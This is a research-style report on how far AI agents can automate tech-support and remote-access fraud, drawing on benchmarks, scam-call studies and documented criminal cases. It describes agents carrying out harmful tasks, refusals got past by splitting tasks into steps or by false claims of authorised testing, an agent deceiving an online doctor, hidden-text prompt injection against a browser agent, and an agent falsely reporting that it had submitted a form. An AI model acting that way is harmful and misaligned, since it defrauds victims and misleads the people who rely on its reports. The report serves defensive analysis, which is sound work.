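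The columns that apply to a tech-support scam depend on the remote-access software. A Quick Assist session gives the controller a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, while RMM software often accepts typed commands as well. The difference is smaller than it appears in the table, because a controller who can see the screen can usually open a terminal on it. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent built for screen work, opened a terminal when told to disable the firewall. It completed 42% of the tasks overall.

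A model's good behavior as a chatbot is weak evidence that it will behave well as an agent. Given the same 52 text requests in both roles, Claude 4 Sonnet complied with 4% as a chatbot and 21% as an agent, and Llama 3.3 complied with 10% and 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception that the researchers' summary does not mention. It complied with 29% as a chatbot and 17% as an agent.

### Instructions that look harmless

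Most of CUAHarm's instructions make their malicious purpose plain, which gives a model a reason to refuse. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions that contain no hint of harm. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, released in April 2026, has 300 tasks written by hand. In 159 of them, the danger is already on the screen, such as a phishing page that asks for a password. In the other 141, the agent does the damage by carrying out a normal-looking request, such as forwarding a document that turns out to contain confidential passwords. Opening a phishing page doesn't count as harm, but entering personal details there does.

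All six open models, which anyone can download and run, did harm on more than 90% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm on 73% and Claude 4.5 Opus on 48%. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if the agent did harm in any run. An agent with a 35% chance of doing harm in each run would therefore score about 73%. The measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates the risk in any single run.

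When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. Once they had started, they rarely stopped, even if something harmful appeared. A tech-support session can run for hours and may begin with what looks like an honest repair, so a check that works mainly at the start would miss much of the session.

Dividing up the work weakened refusals further. When GPT-5 planned each task and handed it to Claude 4.5 Sonnet in pieces, the share of tasks with a harmful run rose from 73% to 93%. The researchers then retested Sonnet on 43 tasks it had consistently refused on its own. It did harm on 28% of them when given the original instructions and on 79% when given the list of smaller steps. A step such as typing a username looks innocent unless the instructions also show whose account it is and why someone wants to get in.

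The dual-use problem recurs here because a screenshot doesn't show whether the owner has agreed to the work. The planning model was better placed to refuse because it had the whole request. In a sample of 80 tasks, it refused 15 when it had to hand over each task in one piece and 5 when it handed over each task in very small steps.

OS-Blind measures how easily agents cause harm when nobody asks for a crime, so it is only indirect evidence of how well an agent would serve a criminal. It is more direct evidence that an honest person's agent could be tricked. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that risk in November by rebuilding scam websites that people had reported and sending agents to them. Agents running on six leading models fell for the scams 11% to 35% of the time, depending on the model. They were more likely to make payments than to hand over passwords or cryptocurrency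 wallet details. An agent that can spend its owner's money could therefore lose it to a fake shop without a stranger taking over the computer.

### What newer models can do

Most of the models in CUAHarm are well behind the current ones. In January 2025, OpenAI's first computer-use agent completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on a Linux desktop. By June 2026 the leading models completed most of a revised version called OSWorld-Verified. *Claude Fable 5*, an online guide that reproduces Anthropic's launch figures, lists these scores:

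| Model | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% |

The revision makes the comparison with 2025 inexact, but it can't account for a gain this large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports further gains in computer use over Opus 4.8. Several models were too clumsy to complete CUAHarm's screen tasks, and that problem is probably much smaller now.

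*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmful tasks using physical phones and commercial apps. The researchers gave five models 50 tasks that broke laws or regulations, worded plainly and without any trick to get past the models' safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of the 50. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open model, completed 39 and was faster on average than a person doing the same tasks by hand.

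When the researchers asked GUI-Owl whether instructions were harmful, it correctly identified 69% of them, but it still carried out almost all of the same instructions when it received them as tasks. Failing to recognise harm therefore does not fully explain why it failed to refuse.

The total of 43 covers acts of very different seriousness. The researchers defined misuse by six laws and regulations, and their wider collection includes posts that flaunt wealth or argue against marriage. Such posts would be lawful in many countries, so a model that helps with them hasn't necessarily failed. But the collection also includes fraud. An agent running on GPT-5.4 posted fake offers of concert tickets, then wrote and sent one target a scam message based on their profile and past posts.

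Anthropic's safety tests show a less clear trend in refusals than in ability. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. It also reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier preview of Mythos on coding and computer-use safety. On that evidence, safety in computer use stayed roughly level while ability rose. These tests use different tasks from CUAHarm, so they don't show how many of its 52 tasks a current model would complete.

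Criminals also don't have to use the model that refuses most often. The open models in both OS-Blind and the phone study rarely refused, and someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can change both the model and its instructions.

### Persuading a person

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) reports an early experiment on AI scam calls. The researchers gave GPT-4o a voice, a web browser and directions for five scams, including a bank transfer and a gift-card demand from a fake tax official. To run the tests, they had to get around the model's safeguards on handling passwords. They deliberately left out persuasion by having a researcher play a victim who believed the caller.

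The agent attempted each scam five times on real websites and succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts (36%). It did best at getting into a Gmail account, succeeding in three of five attempts. The transfer through Bank of America's website worked in one of five attempts and took 26 actions and about three minutes. Many attempts failed because the agent misheard a username or password. The agent used its own browser and read each web page's code, so it did not have to operate a victim's computer from screenshots. These results are now a historical baseline. GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, but it completed no tasks in CUAHarm using screen control.

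*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of voice phishing, or "vishing", in live phone calls. The researchers recruited 240 people to play employees of an invented company who had access to sensitive information. An AI caller then tried to talk them into revealing it, and 52% did. The rate was 77% among people given no warning about such calls and 33% among those given the strongest warning.

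The participants lost nothing by revealing an invented company's secrets, so the 52% figure is a poor guide to how many people would give up their own bank password. The difference between the groups is more informative because they all faced the same artificial situation. Warnings helped a great deal, but a third of the best-warned group still gave the information away.

The largest study of AI scam calls, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 4,100 adults in the United States. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of a call and said whether they would do what the caller asked. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The most effective call imitated a relative in distress, and 36% said they would or might comply with it. The call closest to tech-support fraud, which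 was about a Gmail account, was among the least effective.

Nobody in this study talked with the AI, and people may misjudge what they would do under pressure. A live caller could answer objections, which could raise the rate. But the "might" answers also include people who would have hung up after a moment's thought. The low result for account support doesn't rule out AI callers in tech-support fraud, because many victims of that fraud dial the number themselves after seeing a frightening pop-up or, like Welles, because they have a real fault.

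Listening for an artificial voice offers little protection, and a voice that sounds human is no reason to trust the caller. Participants labelled about 70% of the AI voices as AI, but they also took most of the human voices for AI, so they were suspicious of callers in general and not especially good at telling the two apart. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) likewise found that people could not reliably distinguish AI-generated scam calls from recordings of humans.

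The experiment closest to the decisive moment in tech-support fraud took place entirely by text. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance scams, in which criminals build trust for weeks before asking for money. The researchers told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week, but one was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI if asked. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% for the human.

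In this study, people who believed they were talking to a person installed software because an AI asked them to. A tech-support scammer needs a victim to do the same thing, though usually within an hour of first contact rather than after a week. The comparison with humans is weaker evidence, because with 22 volunteers the gap comes down to about six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have found one more useful. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas a professional scammer may have months of practice. Everyone had also agreed to take part in a university study, which probably made an unfamiliar app seem safer.

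Other studies have no human victims. *ScamAgents* (2025) describes a system that plans and conducts simulated scam calls over many turns, keeping track of the conversation so far. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), one AI model plays the scammer and another plays the target. In one sample conversation, the model playing the target thanked the scammer repeatedly and agreed to make a deposit within seven turns. Such simulations can show whether a model will play a scammer and stay coherent. They are poor evidence of whether the scam would work on a person, because a model trained to be agreeable may be much easier to persuade than someone with savings to lose.

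A scam caller also has to state falsehoods without hesitation, and how readily models do so varies between versions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. In some circumstances, it more often followed developers' instructions to assert claims it could identify as false. Anthropic wasn't testing fraud, but the result shows that newer models aren't necessarily harder to use for deception.

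### Recovering when something goes wrong

The 2024 bank transfer is a small example of an agent recovering from errors. In its last 20 actions, the agent failed once to find the recipient, twice to enter the amount, once to move to the next page and once to fill in the date. It retried each time and completed the transfer. The web page did not change while the agent retried.

A surprise from a person is harder to handle. In the phone study, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was trying to buy a prescription drug as an ingredient for a poison. It invented a medical history, persuaded an online doctor to issue a prescription, and paid for the drug. The agent got past a check that a professional was supposed to control, and Sun and colleagues did not play the doctor. This is a single case, though, and an online doctor who expects patients to describe symptoms is much easier to deceive than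 a bank investigator who suspects fraud.

Gressel and colleagues saw a different kind of recovery, from doubt that the agent was human. Some volunteers briefly had this doubt, usually because the agent seemed to know too much. In one conversation, the agent overcame the doubt and went on to form a close bond with the volunteer. It had minutes to compose each message, because the researchers had built in delays to make it seem more human, whereas a caller on the telephone has only a second or two to reply.

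People who run romance scams seem to regard extracting the money as the hardest part of the work to automate. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside such operations, mostly workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. They consistently said that senior staff took over at this stage because it demands improvisation and a close reading of the victim's emotions. These accounts describe the business as it worked between 2022 and 2025, and habit or distrust may explain some of the practice, but the people running the scams had a strong financial interest in judging correctly when senior staff were needed.

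The computer benchmarks add little here. CUAHarm stops each run after 15 steps, and most successful runs took 10 or fewer. A model that completes 85% of OSWorld-Verified's tasks still fails about one in seven, even though nobody is trying to stop it on the test machine. The score doesn't show whether those failures are harmless or would be noticeable to a victim.

### From a benchmark to a crime

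In CUAHarm, no person was using the virtual computer alongside the agent. In a real session, the victim might grab the mouse, close the window, or put a relative on the phone. Some administrator prompts may appear only to the victim, so the agent would have to talk them through a step it couldn't see. The agent in CUAHarm also already had the administrator password, and it worked on Linux, while most households use Windows, a Mac or a phone.

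A remote connection can also be slow. If the screen image is two seconds old when the model receives it and the model takes several more seconds to choose an action, a button may have moved before the click arrives. People adjust to this easily. None of these studies measured how agents perform over a poor remote connection to someone else's computer.

The benchmarks also end too early to measure theft. CUAHarm's check is complete once the firewall is off, but a theft succeeds only when the money is out of reach. Before then, a bank may ask questions, delay the payment or freeze the account, as OCBC did for the retiree in Singapore. A tester could count a transfer as a success because the form went through, even if the bank then stopped the payment and the criminal got nothing.

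Other differences favour the criminal. Tian and colleagues gave each agent one attempt and note that an attacker who sent further instructions along the way might do better. Suppose a scam has six technical stages and an agent gets through each one 85% of the time. With one try at each stage, it completes all six about 38% of the time. With a second try at every stage, that rises to 87%, provided that failures are independent and do no lasting damage. Many failures on a web page meet these conditions, but a failed lie usually doesn't, because a suspicious victim may hang up, and several rejected transfers may alert the bank.

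A criminal can also give the agent only part of the job. A person could do the talking while an agent searches the files, or an AI voice could make the first call and pass willing victims to a person. The evidence supports this kind of division much better than it supports full replacement. With the work divided, an agent could be useful to a scammer long before it could do everything Alex did.

None of these studies comes close to testing the full sequence, in which an agent would contact a person, persuade them to install remote-access software, operate their computer through it, get past the bank's checks or lock the device, and respond to whatever the person did in the meantime.

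| Study | Who responded to the AI | What the AI controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Nobody | A virtual Linux computer |
| Fang and colleagues | A researcher playing a trusting victim | Its own browser, on real websites |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | 240 role-players, in live calls | Nothing |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 volunteers who took it for a person | Nothing, though it asked them to install an app |
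| Sun and colleagues | An online doctor, in one reported case | A test phone |
| Heiding and colleagues | 4,100 people judging recordings or transcripts | Nothing |

None of them had an agent control a device belonging to the person it was trying to persuade. *Jailbreaking AI Models to Phish Elderly Victims* describes a similar gap in research on AI-written phishing, where few studies both get a model to misbehave and measure the harm its output could do to people.

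Multiplying the separate results wouldn't fill this gap, because the jobs interfere with one another. The victim hears silence while the agent looks for a button, and a password prompt at the wrong moment can undo an hour of reassurance. Only Fang and colleagues had an agent talk on the phone and operate an account during the same call. Their longest successful call took about three minutes, while Welles's calls lasted nearly five hours.

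## Have criminals used AI to control other people's devices?

Yes, though a person has stayed in charge in every well-documented success. In March and April 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal controlled eight computers in a dental clinic by telling an AI coding agent in plain language what he wanted. Other criminals have used AI to write remote-control tools, decide what to tap on a phone's screen, or talk to victims. As of early December 2026, no case appears to have become public in which one AI system talked a person into giving up control of a device and then operated it.

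News reports often don't distinguish between these uses of AI. A criminal who used AI to write software may still have to control each computer by hand, and one who uses AI to answer the phone may never access a victim's computer.

### Eight computers in a dental clinic

The most direct evidence comes from 200 logs of one criminal's sessions with Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that people direct by typing. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses the logs, which run from 19 March to 21 April 2026. The man, known online as bandcampro, ran a small botnet, a group of computers that a criminal controls through a server. All eight computers were in the same dental clinic and gave him access to its database.

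He asked the agent in Russian which machines were online, or what files were on the doctor's computer, and never typed commands into the botnet's controls himself. The agent turned each question into commands, sent them to the right machine and reported the results. It also wrote the server's software, installed it and repaired faults. The man chose the victims and decided what to look for, but the agent also made proposals he hadn't asked for. TrendAI, the research arm of the security company Trend Micro, counted 59 of them.

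The "six minutes" in the title is how long the agent took to set up a new server on 23 March, following a written guide and fixing two errors along the way. The man had asked for a replacement because firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block connections to the old server. But none of the clinic's computers had connected to the new server by the time he came back from a break an hour and a half later. The agent eventually worked out that the old and new servers were splitting the traffic between them, and told him to shut the old one down. He regained control of all the machines two hours and forty minutes after he started. That was still quick for one person, since part of the time was his break.

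TrendAI also says that he did just 11% of the work, but that figure is his share of the text in the logs. Coding agents write at length, and a short instruction to pick the next victim can matter more than several pages of code.

Gemini refused some of his requests. When he asked for a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible, the agent replied that its security policy strictly prohibited this, even on a test network. If he couldn't get around a refusal, he moved on to another task. Several other times, the agent's safeguards were triggered, but it then suggested how he could do the same thing by hand.

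The agent complied with many of his other requests. It used people's leaked passwords to guess variants they might be using now, and a few of these guesses gave him access to the controls of other people's websites. It also went through a victim's stolen passwords, identified the company whose systems the victim could enter, and found an internal administration page there. That attempt failed because the session had grown too long for the model to keep track of what it was doing. One of his standing instruction files falsely described the agent as an authorised security tester, which may explain some of this compliance.

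The closest thing to tech-support fraud in the logs is a plan he discussed with the agent for a telephone-based cryptocurrency fraud against elderly people in the United States and Canada. He had the agent develop a scam bot, and the agent recommended psychological tricks for the bot to use. TrendAI does not report any calls to victims. At the clinic, the agent didn't have to persuade anyone. It worked through typed commands, which every model in the CUAHarm tests handled better than a screen.

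### An agent that chose its own targets

Another criminal left far more of the decisions to an agent, with worse results. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to find and attack servers. Unit 42 found only one instruction from the hacker in it.

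The agent began with a known flaw in one product, found 84 servers running that product and judged that probably none was worth pursuing. It then compared ten product families, looked for recently published attack code, and chose a program with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a web form that worked without a login, but every form the agent found on those servers required one. It checked more than 50 other servers and found no usable form there either.

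The agent compromised nothing. Working by hand, the same hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the agent only narrowly failed, because servers with weaker settings would have let it in. That seems to overstate a little how close it came, since requiring a login is one of the most ordinary precautions. The session does show that an agent can pick targets, give up on them and pick others without asking anyone, and that the number of targets it scans is a poor measure of harm.

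### Gemini's taps on a phone

Both of those agents worked by typing commands. PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, used an AI model to decide where to tap. ESET, a Slovak security company, discovered it in February 2026.

PromptSpy poses as an update to a banking app. It requests accessibility access, which lets it operate the phone, and then displays a loading message. Behind that message, it opens the list of recent apps and sends Gemini a text description of everything on the screen, including each item's position. Gemini returns an action, such as a long press at a particular point. PromptSpy performs the action and sends back a description of the new screen. A computer-use agent runs the same loop with screenshots instead of text.

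The loop's only purpose is to pin the program in the list of recent apps so that neither the owner nor Android can easily close it. Phone makers put this option in different places, so a fixed sequence of taps doesn't work across models, but Gemini can find the option on nearly any phone.

A person does everything after that. PromptSpy has its own VNC component, which lets someone elsewhere watch the screen and tap, swipe and type as if they were holding the phone. It can also capture the lock-screen PIN. The program's code fixes the choice of model and Gemini's instructions, so the criminal can't simply tell Gemini to open the bank's app instead. Describing this case as AI taking over phones would therefore overstate it.

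ESET doesn't mention Gemini refusing any requests. Gemini had little reason to refuse, because pinning an app is a normal request and nothing in it shows that the app is malicious. The OS-Blind tests showed the same weakness in computer-use agents.

PromptSpy has no confirmed victims. ESET had not seen it on its customers' devices and said it might be only a proof of concept. The copies came from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and somebody in Argentina had uploaded four of them. ESET also traced a website that had distributed the program and a page that apparently imitated a bank, both already offline. Somebody had therefore prepared to deceive bank customers, which makes it less likely that PromptSpy was only an experiment.

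PromptSpy covers uninstall buttons with invisible rectangles that intercept taps, so an uninstall button that does nothing may be a sign of a program like this one. The phone's owner can remove the program normally after restarting in safe mode, which disables apps that the owner has added. Google's built-in malware scanner also blocks the known versions.

### Hidden access built with a coding agent

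Criminals can also use AI before they take over a device. *Gryxa*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a toolkit that turned legitimate remote monitoring and management software into hidden access to other people's computers. One person apparently built and ran it. Its management console listed 324 computers, 69 of them online when ReliaQuest examined the code. ReliaQuest investigated one of the listed machines itself but cautions that not every entry is necessarily a confirmed victim.

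The maker kept the code in a public repository, which provides strong evidence that AI helped. Most of the saved changes list a commercial AI coding agent as co-author. The maker also wrote standing guidance for the agent, notes to carry over between sessions, and 35 numbered accounts of installations that went wrong. Later changes to the code fix the problems in those accounts. In one case, code meant to defeat a protection for passwords saved in Chrome appeared about an hour after the protection was first mentioned, although ReliaQuest did not confirm that the code works.

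How often the coding agent refused is unknown, because ReliaQuest has none of the maker's conversations with it. Two of the scripts carry a comment falsely stating that they are for authorised laboratory or competition use, which ReliaQuest thinks was probably meant to get the agent to cooperate. ReliaQuest also describes the model as "jailbroken", meaning that someone had talked it out of its safeguards, but it infers this from the comment and the nature of the code. The agent may instead have gone along with the requests because they looked like system administration, since the rest of the repository uses that job's vocabulary.

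Once installed, Gryxa collects passwords saved in the browser and checks them against about 40 cryptocurrency and financial websites. It also flags computers that have cryptocurrency wallets. According to the maker's notes, a person then returns through the remote-access session and opens the wallets by hand. AI helped write the program that finds the money, but nothing suggests that AI operates the computer during the theft.

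Gryxa is unusually hard to remove. In the case ReliaQuest investigated, defenders deleted the RMM program they could see, and the toolkit was back within seven days. A component they had missed collected records of the removal, which could reveal their tools and accounts, and sent them to the criminal. If Gryxa loses contact with its server, it tries to disable and then uninstall the computer's security software within roughly ten minutes. ReliaQuest therefore advises defenders to block the criminal's servers at the edge of the network first and then remove every component in one pass. They should also wait until the computer is clean before installing their own remote-access tool, because Gryxa may remove it.

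### A fake bank warning and a person on the telephone

An operation against bank customers in Mexico looks much more like tech-support fraud. Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, came across it on 18 June 2026 and named its toolkit SCMBANKER. Parts of the toolkit date to at least October 2025.

The victim first sees a web page with a fake test of whether they are human. After a picture puzzle, the page displays instructions to run a command on their own computer, and running it installs the toolkit. A fake Windows update then fills the screen and the mouse pointer stops moving, which keeps the victim waiting while the installation finishes. No genuine human check requires anyone to run a command, so the time to close the page is when that instruction appears.

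From then on, a person monitors the victim's device. When the victim opens a bank's website, the toolkit alerts the criminal and sends a series of screenshots. If the victim looks worth the effort, the criminal can cover the screen with a fake bank warning that won't close and tells the victim to call for help. The criminal can also redirect the browser to a fake bank page, or divert a payment by replacing an account number the victim has copied. Comparing the pasted number with the original before paying would reveal the replacement.

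To gain full control, the criminal installs Remote Utilities, a legitimate commercial remote-access product. It connects out to the criminal on its own, shows no notifications, and no longer appears in the Windows list of programs the user can uninstall.

The bank warning looks like the fake lock screen in an ordinary tech-support scam, but it appears after the criminal's software is already installed. Someone who can't close such a warning, or who sees it again after a restart, should assume that a stranger has access to the computer and disconnect it from the internet.

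Elastic Security Labs infers from the scripts' style that AI's role was to write them. The scripts have tidy banner headings and explanatory comments, and in one place they disguise some names but explain each one beside it, which defeats the purpose. This is weaker evidence than Gryxa's record of co-authorship, because a careful beginner or someone copying from several places could produce some of these features. But so many of them appear throughout the toolkit that Elastic's conclusion is probably right. There are no conversations with a model to show whether it refused anything. Elastic suggests that the angry profanity in two scripts came from frustration or from attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

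The criminals' own control panels show labelled machines and a running count of victims, so people have certainly been affected. Elastic gives no total.

### AI in the conversation

In all of these cases, a person did any talking. Large scam operations in Southeast Asia have used AI to do it. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, worked with the Associated Press to examine two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used, by interviewing scammers and analysing the tools' source code, their marketing and the companies behind them.

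One product, KT Smart Translation, combined four AI translation services covering more than 100 languages. It also had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that could play a role once the user gave it knowledge of an industry, so a scammer with little schooling could sound like an engineer or a financial specialist. The other, from the supplier 007TG, let scammers manage conversations on 15 messaging platforms, send automatic AI-written replies and pass a victim from one colleague to another. Another 007TG product monitored the workers, some of whom were victims of trafficking. It tracked emotional changes in targets' replies, probably to check whether the workers were meeting their quotas.

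These functions deal with messages and staff, and people still ran the scams. The source code is good evidence of what the tools could do, but it doesn't show how often victims read machine-written messages or whether those messages helped the scams succeed. C4ADS says only that the chatbots "likely" help scammers, and the number of victims is unknown.

A product called ATHR goes further and lets AI answer the phone. According to Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (April 2026), ATHR sells for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. It sends emails that look like security alerts from companies such as Google, Microsoft and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, each with a phone number. Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* explains that a victim who calls reaches either a human scammer or an AI voice agent, which tries to get their account login and verification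 codes. The voice agent follows a ten-section script, and fake login pages send what the victim types to the criminal during the call.

ATHR's emails often pass the standard checks on whether a message comes from the sender it names, so an email program may not flag them. As with the refund scam, the safest response is to ignore the number in the alert and open the account in the usual way.

ATHR combines an AI caller with the takeover of accounts, not devices. Somebody with a stolen Google or Microsoft account may still be able to lock the owner's phone or laptop remotely, but neither description of ATHR mentions a case of this.

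### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. A complaint gets this label if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, so the total can include crimes that didn't involve AI. For example, it could include complaints from a man who thought a caller's voice sounded artificial and a woman who lost her savings to an investment site that falsely advertised trading with AI.

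The category also provides very little evidence about control of devices. The FBI describes criminals using AI for false profiles, chat scripts, convincing business emails, cloned voices and videos of celebrities. These all deceive people, and none involves operating a victim's computer. Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses.

Tech and customer support fraud appears in 574 of the AI-related complaints, with losses of $19.5 million. That is about 1.2% of all complaints about this kind of fraud and 0.9% of the losses. The average loss in those 574 complaints was about $33,900, compared with $44,700 for tech-support fraud as a whole, so these figures show no sign that AI leads to larger losses per victim. The count may be incomplete, because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 complaints, and the FBI doesn't explain why the rest of the AI-related complaints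 are missing.

Some complainants probably report AI that wasn't used, while others miss AI that was. The FBI stresses the missed cases. It says the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams as a whole demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI. There is also no way to tell from these figures whether the problem is growing, because the FBI did not record this label in its tables for 2023 and 2024.

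### One system for the call and the takeover

In fully automated tech-support fraud, one AI system would both talk to the victim and operate the victim's device. In the known cases, no single AI system has done both.

| Case | Who or what dealt with the victim | Who or what operated the device | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental clinic botnet | Unknown | An AI agent, on one man's instructions | Eight computers in one clinic |
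| PromptSpy | A false banking app | Gemini for one step, otherwise a person | None confirmed |
| Gryxa | Probably an email with a false invoice | Ordinary software, then a person | 324 computers listed, not all confirmed |
| SCMBANKER | A false web page, then a person by telephone | Ordinary software, then a person | Some, but no total |
| Scam-compound tools | People, with AI translation and replies | Nobody | Unknown |
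| ATHR | An AI voice agent or a person | Nobody, since it takes account logins | Unknown |

Researchers have come closer than any criminal in the table to having AI both talk to a victim and control the victim's device. In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested a voice agent that handled a call and a bank transfer together, though it worked in its own browser and not on a victim's device. Criminals have these two capabilities separately. The man who used an agent to control the dental clinic's computers was also planning telephone fraud, and he could have bought an AI caller for $4,000.

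If criminals have already used an AI agent to control a victim's device through remote-access software, investigators could easily have missed it. The software delivers clicks and key presses without recording what produced them, so the victim's computer would hold much the same traces whether a person or a program had been in control. PromptSpy's use of AI was detectable because it contacted Gemini from the phone. An agent running on the criminal's own computer and working through an ordinary remote session would leave no such trace on the victim's device.

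Investigators often learned about AI's part in the known cases because somebody was careless. Gryxa's maker published the code. The people behind SCMBANKER left their files in a folder that anyone could open. The Chinese-speaking hacker was more careful and emptied some of his folders after use, but his agent exposed his whole home folder to the internet while carrying out one of his commands. Without these mistakes, investigators would have had only some malicious software and a list of connections to work from, and might never have known how much an AI had done.

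Victims are also not well placed to report the use of AI. Heiding and colleagues found that people are not good at telling AI voices from human ones, so a victim's impression of the caller is poor evidence. The records of such a crime would be scattered. The telephone company would have a record of the call, the remote-access software vendor might know when the session took place, and the bank would see a payment from its customer's own computer. An AI company might hold the agent's instructions, but not if the criminal ran an open model on their own hardware.

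The lack of a reported case is some evidence that criminals are not widely using a single system for the call and the takeover, because a security company would probably have found it and published. These companies are keen to announce firsts. ESET presented PromptSpy as the first known Android malware to use generative AI while running, and ReliaQuest called Gryxa the first operation it had seen that AI had helped to build and carry out to such an extent. Security companies could much more easily miss a few cases against households, because a family that has lost its savings is unlikely to hire one to find out whether a person or an AI was controlling the computer.

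## How far does the comparison between a human operator and an AI agent hold?

The comparison holds best when an agent replaces the human scammer in an ordinary remote-access session. The victim's computer receives the same clicks and key presses through the same software, and the agent has whatever privileges the session gives it. The history of remote-access fraud is a poorer guide to cases where a criminal puts an agent on the victim's device or deceives an agent the victim already uses.

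### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | Where the agent runs | Who instructs it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criminal's agent | Outside the victim's device, connected through remote-access software | The criminal | A scammer using Quick Assist or RMM software |
| A planted agent | On the victim's device | The criminal | Malware |
| The victim's own agent | On the victim's device or a cloud computer | The victim, until a scam misleads it | A person who trusts a fake shop or bank page |

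Most advice about human scammers applies equally to the criminal's agent. A standard account restricts both in the same way, and disconnecting the computer from the internet cuts both off.

A planted agent is closer to malware. The criminal has to get an unfamiliar program past security software, which usually allows genuine remote-access products. The program also needs access to a model. PromptSpy contacted Gemini over the internet, so disconnecting the phone would have stopped the functions that relied on Gemini. An agent using a small model on the device could keep working offline, perhaps searching through files, but it couldn't send anything out until the connection returned.

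A criminal who deceives the victim's own AI agent does not need to connect to the device. The criminal puts up a web page or sends an email, and the agent that reads it already has access to its owner's accounts and card details. The victim has no remote session to cut off and no remote-access program to find afterwards. The refund scam is the nearest human parallel, because the victim logs in to the bank and may send the money personally.

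### Tests of a victim's own agent

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes three tests from August 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Its built-in agent can click, type and fill in forms while using the accounts the browser's owner is signed in to.

In one test, the researchers opened a fake Walmart shop in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. Over several runs, the agent sometimes refused, sometimes asked the user to complete the checkout, and sometimes entered the saved address and card details and paid without asking.

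Another test used an email supposedly from an investment manager at Wells Fargo but sent from a new address at a public email service. It linked to a phishing page that criminals were already using. Comet opened the link, treated the page as the bank's and invited the user to log in. In the remaining test, a page contained hidden text meant only for the agent, which then clicked a button and downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a criminal could have supplied malware.

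These tests show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Guardio tested one browser and gave no success rates. It also sells protection against online scams, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The shop test began with the fake shop already open, so it did not test whether the agent would have chosen that shop by itself.

Guardio's March 2026 follow-up, *AgenticBlabbering*, used a version of the refund scam. The user asked Comet to log in to a pet shop's website and submit a refund form. Comet rejected the first page as likely phishing. The researchers had an automated system rework the page, and Comet accepted the fourth version less than four minutes after the test began. It entered the login details and reported that it had submitted the form. No form existed, but a user who received that report would have had no reason to check.

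Guardio argues that a page which deceives one copy of an agent will deceive everyone who uses that agent. That would differ from telephone fraud, where a scammer has to persuade each victim separately. The argument is plausible but too strong, because Comet behaved differently in repeated runs of the same shop test, and a vendor that learns of a page that deceives its agent can update the agent for all users at once. The ScamWorld tests give a better idea of how often current agents fall for scams, because they measured failure rates for six leading models.

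### Whose approval the agent asks for

Many agents ask their user to confirm a risky step, such as a payment. This works when the user is also the person who could lose the money, but a criminal's agent would be asking the criminal to confirm.

Suppose an AI agent had done the typing for "Alex", who wired $85,000 out of David Welles's account. The agent would fill in the transfer form, then stop and ask on Alex's screen whether to send the money, and Alex would say yes. The confirmation might help him catch a mistyped account number, but it would not protect Welles.

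Quick Assist asks the device holder whether a helper may see or control the screen, while the agent asks the criminal whether to go ahead with the transfer. Neither asks Welles whether he wants to send $85,000. His agreement to the connection is not agreement to the transfer, even if the law recognises consent obtained by a lie.

The model could still refuse, whatever its user wants, but only if it recognises the theft, which a screenshot may not reveal. A person working in a scam call centre may not care, but usually knows that the customer on the line is being cheated.

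A planted agent has the same gap, because it also takes its instructions from the criminal. The victim's own agent is the exception, because its questions reach the person at risk. In the runs where Comet handed the checkout over to the card's owner, the owner had a chance to notice the fake shop.

But the owner can only use that chance if they can see what the agent saw. In the bank test, Comet did leave the login to the user, who was looking at a convincing page and had never seen the sender's suspicious address. The request to log in came from a trusted assistant, which may have made the page more believable.

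### The cost of an attempt

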